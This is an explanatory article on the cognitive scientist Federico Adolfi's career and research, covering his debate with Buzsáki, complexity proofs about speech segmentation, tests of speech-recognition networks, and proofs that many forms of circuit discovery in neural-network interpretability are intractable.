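# Federico Adolfi: career and research on computational complexity, cognition and AI interpretability

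## Who is Federico Adolfi, and where has he trained and worked?

Federico Adolfi is a computational cognitive scientist at the Ernst Strüngmann Institute for Neuroscience (ESI) in Frankfurt, Germany. Researchers in his field build mathematical and computer models of abilities such as hearing, language and reasoning. He specialises in computational complexity theory, the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input. He uses it to ask whether a brain could feasibly carry out the computations proposed in theories of the mind. He also uses it to study how hard it is for scientists to find a correct explanation of a mind or a machine.

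His work bears most directly on AI through that second use. Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, large webs of simple numerical units whose connection strengths come from training on data. An engineer can read every connection strength and still not know why the network gives the answers it does. In the abstract of a talk in Göttingen, *On the integration of interpretability theory and experiment across AI*, Adolfi calls such systems "architecturally transparent and yet mechanistically opaque" and argues that the opacity hinders their use in science and society. Inner interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, often by looking for a circuit, a part of the network thought to produce a given behaviour. Adolfi and two colleagues have proved that many versions of that search are infeasible in general. He and five co-authors also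 wrote a disputed proof that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable.

Adolfi has a background in cognitive and brain science, computer science and music, according to Max Planck Law's *Demystifying AI Interpretability* (2025), the notice for a lecture he gave to a non-technical audience on 28 March 2025.

### Buenos Aires and the first Frankfurt post

*Convergence of interoception, emotion, and social cognition* (Adolfi, Couto and colleagues, 2017), published in *Cortex*, lists two Buenos Aires affiliations for Adolfi. One is Agustín Ibáñez's Laboratory of Experimental Psychology and Neuroscience, at the INECO Foundation and Favaloro University, and the other is the faculty of arts and music of the Universidad Católica Argentina. These affiliations don't show which degree, if any, he took at either place.

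The *Cortex* article combined three meta-analyses of brain-scanning (fMRI) studies. It found that sensing the state of one's own body, processing emotion and basic social understanding engage overlapping areas around the right anterior insula and the frontal and temporal lobes. The team then tested patients with damage to those areas, who did worse than healthy controls on all three abilities while their other cognitive functions were preserved.

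Argentina's research council, CONICET, catalogues the same article under Gonzalez Adolfi, Couto and colleagues (2017), so a search for his early work may need to include the surname Gonzalez Adolfi. His later papers are easier to trace because a computer-science bibliography's entry for *Federico Adolfi* links his publications from 2020 to 2023 to the ORCID researcher identifier 0000-0002-4202-5252.

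By 2020 he had moved to Frankfurt. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* lists him as a researcher in the Department of Neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, which studies how people perceive and respond to music, language and art. David Poeppel, a neuroscientist of speech and hearing who also worked at New York University, led the department. He and Adolfi contributed equally to a short commentary in the journal *eNeuro*, published online on 7 August 2020. *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* (Poeppel and Adolfi, 2020) argues that knowledge of the brain's physical machinery should not automatically come first in explaining the mind. The subject is much closer to Adolfi's later work than to his earlier research using brain scans of the insula.

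### The Bristol doctorate

*Computational Complexity of Segmentation* (Adolfi, Wareham and van Rooij, January 2022) lists two new affiliations for Adolfi, the Ernst Strüngmann Institute in Frankfurt and the School of Psychological Science at the University of Bristol in England. He was then a doctoral student at Bristol.

Adolfi belonged to the group there led by Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist who works on perception, language and memory. Bowers is a prominent critic of the idea that artificial neural networks are good models of the human mind. According to the University of Bristol's page *Professor Jeffrey Bowers*, many researchers rank networks by how well they predict human behaviour or brain activity, and treat a good prediction as a sign that network and brain work alike. Bowers objects that this draws a causal conclusion from a correlation. When his group runs controlled experiments,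 changing one variable at a time to test a hypothesis, the networks fail to match people. From 2017 to 2022, Bowers led a project funded by the European Research Council on how humans and networks generalise what they have learned to new cases. Within the group, Adolfi worked on human and machine hearing and, more broadly, on the computational complexity of cognitive abilities.

Adolfi completed his doctorate in 2023, according to *People*, Bowers's list of current and former team members. The university lists the thesis, *Computational Meta-Theory in Cognitive Science: A Theoretical Computer Science Framework*, among Bowers's supervisions. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) cites the thesis as Adolfi's and describes itself as an expansion of it.

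Meta-theory, the term in the thesis's title, is the study of how scientific theories are found, judged and improved. The computational version involves defining a scientist's task as a problem with an input and an output, then working out how hard that problem is for any method. For a neuroscientist who wants to know which cells produce a reflex, the input is the nervous system and the reflex, and the output is a set of cells. One can study how hard this problem is without first choosing a laboratory technique or a search program. The thesis developed this approach and, according to Max Planck Law, applied it to problems in psychology, neuroscience and AI.

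On his website, Adolfi reports two awards from the Cognitive Science Society in 2022 for the segmentation paper, one for computational modelling and one for disciplinary diversity and integration. He also reports that his thesis was nominated for a Bristol prize for outstanding doctoral dissertations, but does not mention winning it.

### Where he has worked since 2023

The sources disagree about whether Adolfi worked in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands. Bowers wrote in his team list that Adolfi was about to start a postdoctoral position at the Donders Centre there, which would have been a natural move because one of his main co-authors works there. But Adolfi's website names only Frankfurt and Bristol. The first version of the circuit paper (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024), posted in October 2024, and the published version of 2025 list the same two places for him. He may not have taken the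 Nijmegen post, or he may have held it without listing it on this paper, but his Frankfurt post is well documented.

His title there varies by source. Max Planck Law called him a postdoctoral researcher in March 2025, while he describes himself as a research scientist. The most recent evidence for dating his description is a news item about an invitation to "Neuroscience Beyond Computation", a week-long workshop at the Lorentz Center, a Dutch venue for scientific meetings. This appears to be the Leiden event that the neuroscientist Francesco Battaglia announced in *Lorentz Center symposium "Brain and Organisms, Neuroscience beyond Computation"* for 16 to 20 March 2026. If so, Adolfi was still describing himself as a Frankfurt scientist shortly before that meeting or later.

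The institute's relation to the Max Planck Society, Germany's large network of basic-research institutes, is also less clear than his job description suggests. He writes "Max Planck Institute ESI", while the 2022 segmentation paper used the more careful "in Cooperation with Max-Planck Society". The society's own notice of the March 2025 lecture, *Demystifying AI Interpretability* (2025), puts the society's name after the institute's. All three establish a close tie but not the institute's legal status, and the change in wording is not good evidence of anything more.

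Since his doctorate, most of Adolfi's public activity has been about interpretability. The circuit paper appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. ICLR selected it as a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers. On 7 September 2024, Adolfi gave the talk *The Scope and Limits of AI Interpretability for Science and Society* at a forum of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (Adolfi, 2024). Six months later he gave the lecture for Max Planck Law, a network of the Max Planck Society's legal research institutes. He has also commented on a *Nature* paper in a *Science* news article.

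### The people he works with

Adolfi has published almost all of his work jointly, with co-authors from quite different fields. His senior co-authors on complexity are Iris van Rooij and Todd Wareham. Van Rooij is a cognitive scientist at the Donders Institute of Radboud University in Nijmegen, and in 2022 was also affiliated with Aarhus University in Denmark. Wareham is a computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland in Canada. In 2019 they published *Cognition and Intractability* with Mark Blokpoel and Johan Kwisthout, a textbook on using complexity theory to test theories of the mind. Adolfi's proofs draw on its techniques.

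Van Rooij and Wareham both worked with Adolfi on segmentation, the cutting of a continuous stream such as speech into units. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023), by Adolfi and van Rooij, examines how hard it is to find the circuit behind a behaviour even with full access to a network. The two also co-wrote *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), which contains the disputed proof about human-like AI. Van Rooij is its first author, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists Olivia Guest, Ronald de Haan and Antonina Kolokolova among the other co-authors. Wareham was not involved in that paper, and his later work with Adolfi is on circuits in artificial networks.

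Martina Vilas joined them for the circuit work. She is in the computer science department at Goethe University Frankfurt, and in 2024 she also used an ESI e-mail address. She was the first author of *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), with Adolfi, Poeppel and Gemma Roig. The Ernst Strüngmann Foundation partly funded that project.

Poeppel and Bowers worked with Adolfi on an experimental study, *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (2022). Adolfi's publication list also includes one paper that fits neither group, a 2024 essay with Laura van de Braak and Marieke Woensdregt on how cognitive scientists choose which problems to study.

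### Four ideas from complexity theory

Adolfi's results depend on a few technical terms, and a single invented example is enough to explain them. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people who notice contradictions among their beliefs give up as few beliefs as possible. To make this precise, the psychologist specifies an input and an output:

- *Input:* a set of n beliefs, and a list of the pairs that contradict each other.
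- *Output:* the smallest set of beliefs whose removal leaves no contradicting pair.

This is a **computational-level model**, which specifies precisely what output a cognitive capacity produces for each input, but not how. The term goes back to the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it follows and from the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The model above defines the right answer for every possible set of beliefs, but leaves open whether people reach that answer with words, images or some unconscious process.

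One way to find the answer is to try every possible set of beliefs to give up. Each belief either stays or goes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 ... = 2ⁿ sets to try. By comparison, a task such as checking every belief against every other takes n² steps. The last column assumes a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

| Beliefs (n) | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
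| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware hardly helps with the 2ⁿ column. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more beliefs in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Complexity theorists therefore mainly distinguish polynomial growth (n², n³ and so on), which they count as feasible, from exponential growth such as 2ⁿ.

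A problem is **intractable** if no method can solve it in general in a feasible amount of time, given standard conjectures. A slow method doesn't show that a problem is intractable, since someone may find a faster one. The usual evidence is a proof that the problem is **NP-hard**, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. The belief problem, which computer scientists call minimum vertex cover, is NP-hard, as Richard Karp proved in 1972. Such proofs normally work by reduction, which means showing how to quickly translate any instance of a problem already known to be hard into an instance of the new problem, so that a solution to the new instance yields a solution to the old one. A fast method for the new problem would then solve the old one quickly too. Inferring that an NP-hard problem is intractable relies on the conjecture P ≠ NP, which holds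 that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly.

If a problem is NP-hard, no method is both fast and right on every input, but there may still be methods that are fast on the inputs that actually occur. Researchers use parameterized complexity to look for such methods by studying which features of an input make the problem hard.

In the belief example, let k be the number of beliefs a person is prepared to give up. One belief in any contradicting pair has to go, so an algorithm can pick a pair and try both options. In each case, it then does the same with the next pair that still contradicts. Each step has two options and uses up one of the k removals, so there are at most 2ᵏ sequences of choices. If following each one takes about n steps, the total is about 2ᵏ·n. For k = 5 and n = 1,000, that is 32 × 1,000 = 32,000 steps, which the same computer finishes in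 a few hundred-thousandths of a second. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets would take a number of steps with 302 digits.

A problem that has such a method is called **fixed-parameter tractable**: the time needed to solve it grows explosively only with a chosen feature of the input, not with the input's overall size. The method is useful only while that feature stays small. At k = 50, the factor 2ᵏ is again about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and a psychologist would have to observe people to find out whether they ever need to drop fifty beliefs at once.

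## What did he study as a doctoral researcher, and how did computational complexity enter?

Adolfi began publishing as a doctoral researcher in 2020, when he argued with the neuroscientist György Buzsáki over whether brain data should ultimately settle questions in psychology.

### The exchange with Buzsáki

Buzsáki, who works at New York University and is known for his research on brain rhythms, thinks neuroscience was wrong to take its vocabulary from philosophy and psychology. Neuroscientists adopted terms such as attention and volition, then searched the brain for whatever corresponds to each one, an approach he calls "outside-in". In his 2019 book *The Brain from Inside Out*, and in a twenty-year-old paper that *eNeuro* published in 2020, he recommends that researchers instead start from a well-described brain event, find out what it does for behaviour, and use brain mechanisms to decide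 which psychological concepts to keep.

Replying to Buzsáki in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) object to what they call "an implicit hierarchy of evidence". They read Buzsáki as treating what is measured in neurons as real, and what is inferred from behaviour as doubtful until neural measurements confirm it. They see no reason for this ranking. Linguists, for example, had good grounds for believing in syllables from comparisons between languages, children's learning and brain injury before recordings of neural activity showed matching signals. Poeppel and Adolfi want researchers to align the two fields' lists of basic parts, and expect that both lists may have to change.

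Poeppel and Adolfi also doubt that anyone really works from the inside out. A researcher who asks how a barn owl locates prey in the dark by sound alone will eventually look at a group of neurons whose input fibres vary systematically in length, and so delay signals by different amounts. It is hard to imagine anyone measuring those fibres so carefully without already suspecting that they helped the owl locate sounds. Poeppel and Adolfi find the same pattern in Buzsáki's research on sharp wave ripples, brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus. He describes the physiology in detail, but then interprets it in psychological terms, as a search through past experience to predict the future. They call this an "implementation sandwich", with psychological assumptions on either side of the brain data.

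Two further examples concern systems whose hardware is fully known. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but the article quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon as saying in 2012 that the map alone had not explained anything. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' methods to a computer chip that ran old video games, and the article calls the outcome humbling. These are good examples of failure, but they can't show that inferring function from hardware is hard in principle, because someone could always answer that better methods are on the way.

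Buzsáki replied in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 084 György Buzsáki and David Poeppel* (2020) that the criticism suited Henry Markram, who had proposed building a brain from the bottom up, better than it suited him. He also agreed that scientists always bring some prior idea to the brain, which concedes much of the argument from the owl. But he still held that between inherited terms and brain mechanisms, the mechanisms "should be the arbitrators, not the other way around". Poeppel answered that cognitive science has equal standing as evidence, so they mainly disagreed about whether brain mechanisms should take priority.

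Adolfi did not take part in the recording but gave his view of the exchange in a blog post, *How does cognitive neuroscience make progress?* He lists the role of brain data as arbiter among the points "still contentious". He asks whether neuroscience has identified its basic parts correctly, and notes that Buzsáki seems to doubt that cognitive science can divide up its subject without reference to the brain. He also thinks Buzsáki's arguments still rely on the idea of unbiased observation of the brain, although Buzsáki readily admits that no observation happens in a vacuum. He suspects that some of the disagreement comes from the two sides studying different things, with one scientist thinking of human language and the other of rats in a maze.

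### The step to complexity theory

The 2020 article contains no complexity theory, but it does cite work by van Rooij and Wareham. Poeppel and Adolfi argue that neuroscientists progress mainly by abduction, which means generating candidate explanations from observations and background knowledge and then choosing the best. For this they cite a 2018 paper on the origin of hypotheses whose authors include van Rooij and Wareham. So Adolfi knew some of their research by May 2020, when he and Poeppel submitted the article, and about a year and a half later he was publishing proofs with them.

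How Adolfi came to complexity theory is a matter of inference. The subject of his first complexity paper, segmentation, probably came from hearing research, since he thanks Poeppel in it for discussions of auditory segmentation. The method probably came from van Rooij and Wareham, and the dispute with Buzsáki may have given him another reason to adopt it. In 2023 Adolfi and van Rooij returned to the question of what a scientist can learn from hardware, this time with proofs about how hard the task is. They presented the results as a contribution to the debate between those who start from the brain's machinery and those who start from its functions. The 2023 work supplies proofs that the worm and chip examples lacked, but it doesn't show that he took up complexity theory for that purpose.

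### Cutting a stream into units

Speech reaches the ear with few pauses between words. Before a listener can identify words, some process seems to be needed to decide where one unit ends and the next begins. Researchers assume that similar processes operate when people listen to music, remember events and watch others act. Many also assume that the problem is hard because there are so many possible boundaries. Poeppel himself had written in 2003 that it is "hard for a brain, and very hard for a computer".

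Adolfi, Wareham and van Rooij (2022), in *A Computational Complexity Perspective on Segmentation as a Cognitive Subcomputation*, tested that assumption by writing the task down as a computational-level model:

- *Input:* a sequence of n items, and a scoring function that gives every possible segment a positive whole number.
- *Output:* the division of the sequence into segments, without gaps or overlaps, that has the highest total score.

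The score represents how useful a segment is to the next process. In speech, it might be how confidently the listener can match a stretch of sound to a word. The model doesn't specify how the next process works.

A sequence of n items can be divided into segments in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because each of the n − 1 gaps between items either contains a cut or doesn't. For 20 items, that is 524,288 divisions. A common proposal is that the brain reduces this number by considering only segments of a certain size. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the number still grows exponentially under a minimum size, a maximum size or both. For instance, if no segment may contain more than two items, 20 items allow only 10,946 divisions, but 100 items allow about 5.7 × 10²⁰.

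None of this makes the problem hard, because the total score is a sum, so the best way to divide the beginning of a sequence doesn't depend on what follows the next cut. For example, suppose the sequence is ANICEMAN, and NICE scores 6, MAN 5, ICE 4, A and AN 2 each, and every other string 1. The best division of ANICE is A + NICE, which scores 8, while AN + ICE scores 6. A program that has worked this out can skip AN + ICE + MAN, because MAN adds 5 points either way.

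A program can therefore go through the sequence item by item and store the best division of the items up to that point. At the twentieth item, it only has to try each length for the last segment, from 1 to 20 items, and look up the best division of the rest. The whole sequence takes 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 comparisons. Computer scientists call this method dynamic programming.

| Items (n) | Possible divisions, 2ⁿ⁻¹ | Comparisons needed, n(n + 1)/2 |
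|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 36 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 210 |
| 100 | about 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 5,050 |

The 2022 proof is less direct and uses graphs. It represents every possible segment as a point and joins two points if their segments overlap. Finding the best division then amounts to a known graph problem, choosing a set of unconnected points that has the lowest total weight and to which no other point can be added (the scores count as negative weights). That problem is NP-hard for graphs in general, but segments are stretches of a single line, and mathematicians already had a fast method for graphs built from such stretches.

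The paper proves that the basic version of the problem is easy, but it does not prove that any version is hard. It leaves open whether the problem becomes intractable when several streams arrive at once and their segments may overlap. The result also assumes that the brain can compute each score quickly. If recognising a stretch of sound as a word is very hard, then so is understanding speech, even if dividing it into segments is easy. The authors acknowledge this and suggest that worries about intractability should focus on the processes that use the segments. The proof removes one reason to look for pauses, rhythms and size limits in speech, which was that no brain could segment speech without them, but such cues may still make listeners more accurate.

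After his doctorate, Adolfi returned to the problem in *Content-agnostic online segmentation as a core operation*, a paper he wrote with Sun and Poeppel for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference. They turned the item-by-item method into a model of a listener and tested how well it could find words using a dictionary of word forms, without access to grammar or meaning. They gave the model the text of *The Little Prince* as unbroken strings of speech sounds, in English and in Chinese, and measured its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the text.

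Rewarding the model only for finding dictionary words worked poorly, because the model broke long words into short ones. Giving common words a higher score made this worse, since common words tend to be short. The best rule rewarded both dictionary words and typical word lengths, with typical lengths calculated by counting each dictionary word once, however often people use it. Weighting the lengths by how often people use each word worked very poorly. The best rule's error rate was about 18% in English and 25% in Chinese. The experiment compared the model's output with the word boundaries in the printed text, so it shows that the method can work on clean input, but not whether people use it.

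### Where speech recognisers failed

While he was working on the segmentation proofs, Adolfi also ran experiments on artificial neural networks with Bowers and Poeppel. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* examines whether networks trained only to transcribe speech come to process it as people do. The team tested four networks. DeepSpeech is a recurrent network, which processes sound in sequence and carries information forward. Silero is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole input. The other two, fairseq-s2t and wav2vec 2.0, use the transformer design now common in language models. Wav2vec 2.0 took the raw sound wave as input, while the other three networks took a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. On undistorted recordings, all four got roughly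 80% of the words right.

The team then distorted the recordings in eight ways. They took the human results from published experiments, the oldest from 1950, instead of testing new listeners. They compared the shapes of the performance curves by eye rather than calculating a single similarity score, because Bowers and others had argued that such scores mislead.

| Distortion | What it does to the speech | Networks compared with people |
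|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | scrambles the sound within short windows | similar; unrecognisable at windows of about 2 milliseconds |
| Reversal | plays short windows backwards | similar; people cope perfectly at 5 to 50 milliseconds |
| Time warping | speeds speech up or slows it down | similar; fast speech is harder than slow |
| Mosaic | blurs the sound into blocks, like pixels | similar; easier than reversal |
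| Chimera | mixes features of speech with noise | similar |
| Masking | covers some windows with noise | networks differ; wav2vec 2.0 is closest |
| Silencing | blanks out some windows | networks differ; wav2vec 2.0 is closest |
| Repackaging | speeds speech up, then inserts silences | all four fail |

In repackaging, experimenters divide speech into short pieces, speed them up, and add silence after each one. For example, a 250-millisecond piece played three times as fast lasts about 83 milliseconds, and 167 milliseconds of silence bring the total back to 250. People struggle to understand speech at nearly three times its normal speed. They understand much more of it when experimenters insert silence, and they do best when the silence roughly makes up for the time lost. With longer silences, they get worse again. Oded Ghitza and Steven Greenberg reported this in 2009, and others have replicated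 it several times.

None of the networks improved. Their errors rose steadily as the silences grew, with no change at the point where the original timing returned. The team varied the compression, the window size and the ratio of sound to silence (from 0.5 to 2), but the human pattern never appeared.

This failure is more informative than the five matches. The authors accept that if the useful information in speech sits at certain timescales, destroying those timescales will hurt any system that depends on it, whether or not it works like a brain. A failure shared by four quite different designs is harder to explain away. Theories of the human effect rely on mechanisms that these networks lacked, such as brain rhythms that need a certain amount of time for each chunk of speech. The authors therefore infer that the networks probably need a different architecture, and that more capacity or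 different training wouldn't be enough. But they didn't train any network on repackaged speech, which would have been the obvious test.

They also connect the result to segmentation. If cutting up speech were intractable in general, brains and machines might both be forced towards the same rare shortcut. Since it is apparently easy, brains and machines have no such pressure to converge. The idea is neat, but the experiment doesn't test it, and the networks' failure has other possible explanations.

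The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI, because the four networks date from 2014 to 2020 and speech recognition has changed a great deal since then. A 2021 comparison by Weerts and colleagues, which used different listening tests on three systems, also found both similarities and differences. Those systems were from the same generation of technology, so neither study shows whether a current recogniser would benefit from the silences.

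### Finding problems in theories

The segmentation result had shown, without any data collection, that a supposed problem did not exist. In an essay published after his doctorate, *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences*, Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt (2024) argue that cognitive science undervalues this kind of work. They define an empirical problem as an observation that a theory has yet to explain, and a theoretical problem as a conflict between a theory and something else that scientists have good reason to accept. For example, a theory that fits every experiment still has a theoretical problem if it requires an intractable computation, because brains have limited time and resources.

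Their clearest example comes from research on how languages evolve. Some models describe a learner who considers every possible language and works out how likely each one is, given what other people have said. These models typically use at most four words and four meanings, and at that size they reproduce patterns from laboratory experiments. If any word may go with any meaning, four of each allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 vocabularies, which a computer can easily check. Ten of each allow 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and an adult native speaker of English knows 25,000 to 50,000 words. Woensdregt and others had proved that this learning problem is intractable, which a large search space alone doesn't establish, as segmentation shows. A faster computer therefore wouldn't let the models handle full-sized vocabularies, and good results with four words are no evidence that the theory explains real languages.

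A model can also be flawed because it works in the laboratory only by assuming something that people can do without. Many models of conversation let speakers find out directly whether they have been understood, for instance by pointing at the object they mean. People on the telephone can't point, but they usually understand each other anyway. When van de Braak and others removed this feedback, their simulated speakers performed no better than chance, even with sophisticated reasoning to compensate, so the models had left much of how people understand each other unexplained.

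Adolfi and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to report such problems without solving them or providing a dataset to test solutions. For processes such as the evolution of language, a realistic dataset may be impossible to collect. They also reject first finding a theory that fits the data and fixing its other faults later, since gradual improvements may not lead from a bad theory to a good one.

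The case is persuasive, although most of the detailed examples come from the authors and their close collaborators. It also depends on how well a formal model captures the theory it represents. If one version of a theory is proved intractable, its defenders can still propose another, perhaps one that applies only to the inputs people actually encounter. The authors welcome that response. They describe a study of communication in which van Rooij and others began with an intractable model, then used parameterized complexity to find restrictions that made it feasible. Experimenters could then check whether real conversations meet those restrictions.

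## What has he found about the difficulty of explaining neural networks from the inside?

Adolfi and his co-authors have proved that many versions of the problem of finding a circuit in a neural network are intractable, even for a researcher who can read every connection strength and switch off any neuron.

A small invented network shows what such a researcher is looking for. It has two inputs, rain and snow, and one output, which recommends a coat or doesn't. Four neurons sit in between:

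| Neuron | Comes on for | Points it sends to the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | rain | 2 |
| B | rain | 1 |
| C | rain | 1 |
| D | snow | 2 |

The output recommends a coat if it receives at least 2 points. On a rainy day without snow it receives 4. Leaving aside the input and output neurons, which every circuit here has to keep, the researcher could ask for:

- **A sufficient circuit**, a set of neurons that gives the same answer as the whole network when everything else is gone. On the rainy day, A is enough by itself, and so are B and C together.
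- **A minimal circuit**, a sufficient circuit with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it. A is minimal. So is the pair B and C, although it isn't the smallest circuit available.
- **A necessary circuit**, a set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. A and B form one, because without them only C is left and its single point is too few.

These answers are *local* because they hold for one input, the rainy day. A *global* circuit has to match the network on every possible input. A alone fails, since it does nothing when it snows, but A and D together pass. Someone who tested only rainy days would wrongly conclude that A explains the network's advice about coats.

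### From brains to artificial networks

Adolfi first presented proofs about this kind of search at two mathematical psychology meetings in June and July 2023. He and van Rooij imagined a neuroscientist who has a complete wiring map, can observe and disturb every neuron, and wants to know which circuit is enough to produce a behaviour in response to a stimulus. They proved that the task is intractable even without the incomplete maps and limited access that neuroscientists often blame for their difficulties, and that accepting an approximate answer doesn't help.

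Their proofs concerned abstract biological networks, which they modelled as general graphs. These results don't automatically apply to artificial networks, because a problem that is hard for graphs in general can be easy for a special kind of graph, as segmentation had turned out to be.

In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham challenged what they call "folklore" in the cognitive sciences. Many researchers hope to train a network on a human task and read off a theory of how the task works. They expect this to be easier than studying a brain because nothing in the network is hidden. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard, both for one input and for all inputs. They concluded that full access does not by itself make a network easy to explain, and that finding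 any theories inside trained networks might be as hard as finding theories by other means has been. They reasonably called this evidence preliminary, since it covers only two versions of one question.

### Turning questions about circuits into problems

The same three authors published a paper at ICLR in 2025 that covers many more questions. They analysed the multi-layer perceptron, a network whose neurons form layers, with connections only from one layer to the next. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by the strength of that connection, adds up the results and a fixed number called a bias, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The final neurons instead turn their totals into 0 or 1. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain multi-layer perceptrons as components.

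The authors wrote each question as a problem with an input and an output. One of them reads, in words:

- *Input:* a multi-layer perceptron, one input to it, and a size limit.
- *Output:* a circuit within the size limit that gives the same answer as the whole network on that input, or a report that there isn't one.

Replacing "on that input" with "on every possible input" gives the global problem. Other changes, such as dropping the size limit or requiring the circuit to be minimal, produce further variants. The table gives the main results. In the intractable searches, the researcher sets a limit on the number of neurons. The "small features" are the network's depth, its number of output neurons, its largest connection strength and the size of the circuit requested.

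| What the researcher asks for | In general | With small features | Approximate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit | intractable | intractable | intractable |
| A minimal sufficient circuit | intractable | intractable | open |
| The number of sufficient circuits | intractable | intractable | not applicable |
| Neurons that change the answer when removed or fixed at a set value | intractable | intractable | intractable |
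| Neurons that carry an answer over when their activity is copied from another input | intractable | intractable | intractable |
| A necessary circuit | intractable | intractable | intractable |
| Whether an answer survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen set | intractable | feasible if the chosen set is small | largely open |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | feasible for one input | – | – |
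| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | feasible | – | – |

The question about surviving damage, for example, is easier to answer when the chosen set of neurons is small. With 20 neurons in the set, there are about a million ways to remove some of them, however large the rest of the network is, and a computer can try them all. Checking every possible input as well is feasible only if the network also has few input neurons.

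### Why finding a small circuit is hard

One of the proofs translates a puzzle that computer scientists call clique into a question about a neural network. The puzzle is to work out, from a list of who knows whom at a party, whether there is a group of, say, four guests who all know each other. It is NP-hard when the group size isn't fixed.

The network has one neuron for each guest and one for each pair of guests who know each other. A single input neuron switches on all the guest neurons. A pair neuron comes on only if both of its guests' neurons are present, and the output is 1 only if at least six pair neurons are on. A sufficient circuit of at most 12 neurons must include the input neuron, the output neuron and at least six pair neurons, which leaves room for at most four guests. Four guests form exactly six pairs, so the circuit can work only if all four know each other. A fast method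 for finding small circuits would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

For a group of 20, the limit rises to 212 neurons, but the network still has only four layers. This is why shallow networks are no easier. If a small depth made the search feasible, it would also make the puzzle feasible in a way that complexity theorists think is impossible.

Some kinds of approximation fail for a related reason. Suppose a program always found a circuit at most ten neurons larger than the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues build a larger network from 11 linked copies of the original and run the program on that. At most ten surplus neurons are spread over 11 copies, so at least one copy has none, and in that copy the program has found the smallest circuit exactly. They also ruled out methods that can get as close to the smallest size as the user likes, given more computing time. These results don't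 rule out a method that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size, which might be good enough in practice.

Some of these intractable problems are harder than others. Researchers can quickly check a proposed circuit for a single input by running it. They can therefore translate the search into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing solvers often handle well despite its hardness. Checking a circuit for all inputs is itself hard, because every extra on-off input neuron doubles the number of inputs to test. Adolfi and his coauthors proved that the search for a sufficient circuit that works for all inputs belongs to a harder class of problems, for which no such translation is thought to exist. They think this partly explains why experimenters keep finding circuits that look right on a test dataset but fail elsewhere.

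### A circuit that is feasible to find

The main constructive proposal from Adolfi and his co-authors is to look for what they call *quasi-minimal* circuits. Every neuron in a minimal circuit is essential, whereas in a quasi-minimal circuit the researcher knows of one essential neuron and others may be superfluous.

The coat network shows how to find one for the rainy day. Choose any order for removing the neurons, for instance B, D, A, C. With all four in place the network recommends a coat, and with none it doesn't, so somewhere along the way the answer has to change. The search then goes as follows:

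1. Test the halfway point, with B and D gone. A and C send 3 points, so the network still recommends a coat, and the change must come later.
2. Test halfway through the remainder, with A gone too. C sends 1 point, so the recommendation disappears.
3. Return the circuit A and C, with A as the essential neuron.

The method doesn't reveal that C is superfluous. But each test halves the remaining stretch, so a network with a million neurons needs only about 20 tests. Removing neurons can restore an answer that an earlier removal destroyed, but this doesn't matter, because the search only has to find one place where the answer changes. A researcher can also choose the order of removal to favour small circuits.

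Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain the mixed record of existing tools. Their example is a program that Arthur Conmy and others published in 2023. It removes components one at a time and leaves each one out if the network's behaviour hardly changes. The program is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the intractable problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why it finds interesting circuits but leaves surplus parts in them. The explanation is plausible, though their proofs leave open whether finding a minimal circuit is still hard when its size doesn't matter.

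### Do the proofs apply to trained networks?

The party network is artificial, and no one would get it by training. The networks people want to explain might all be easy cases, even though the general problem is NP-hard. For example, training could produce tidy modules that a simple search would find.

The authors reply that too little is known about the structure of trained networks to assume they are easy to explain, so it makes sense to begin with what is possible without such assumptions. They also point to experiments in which current methods disagree with each other or find circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites further evidence from 2025, in which one discovery method produced markedly different circuits when researchers merely paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour.

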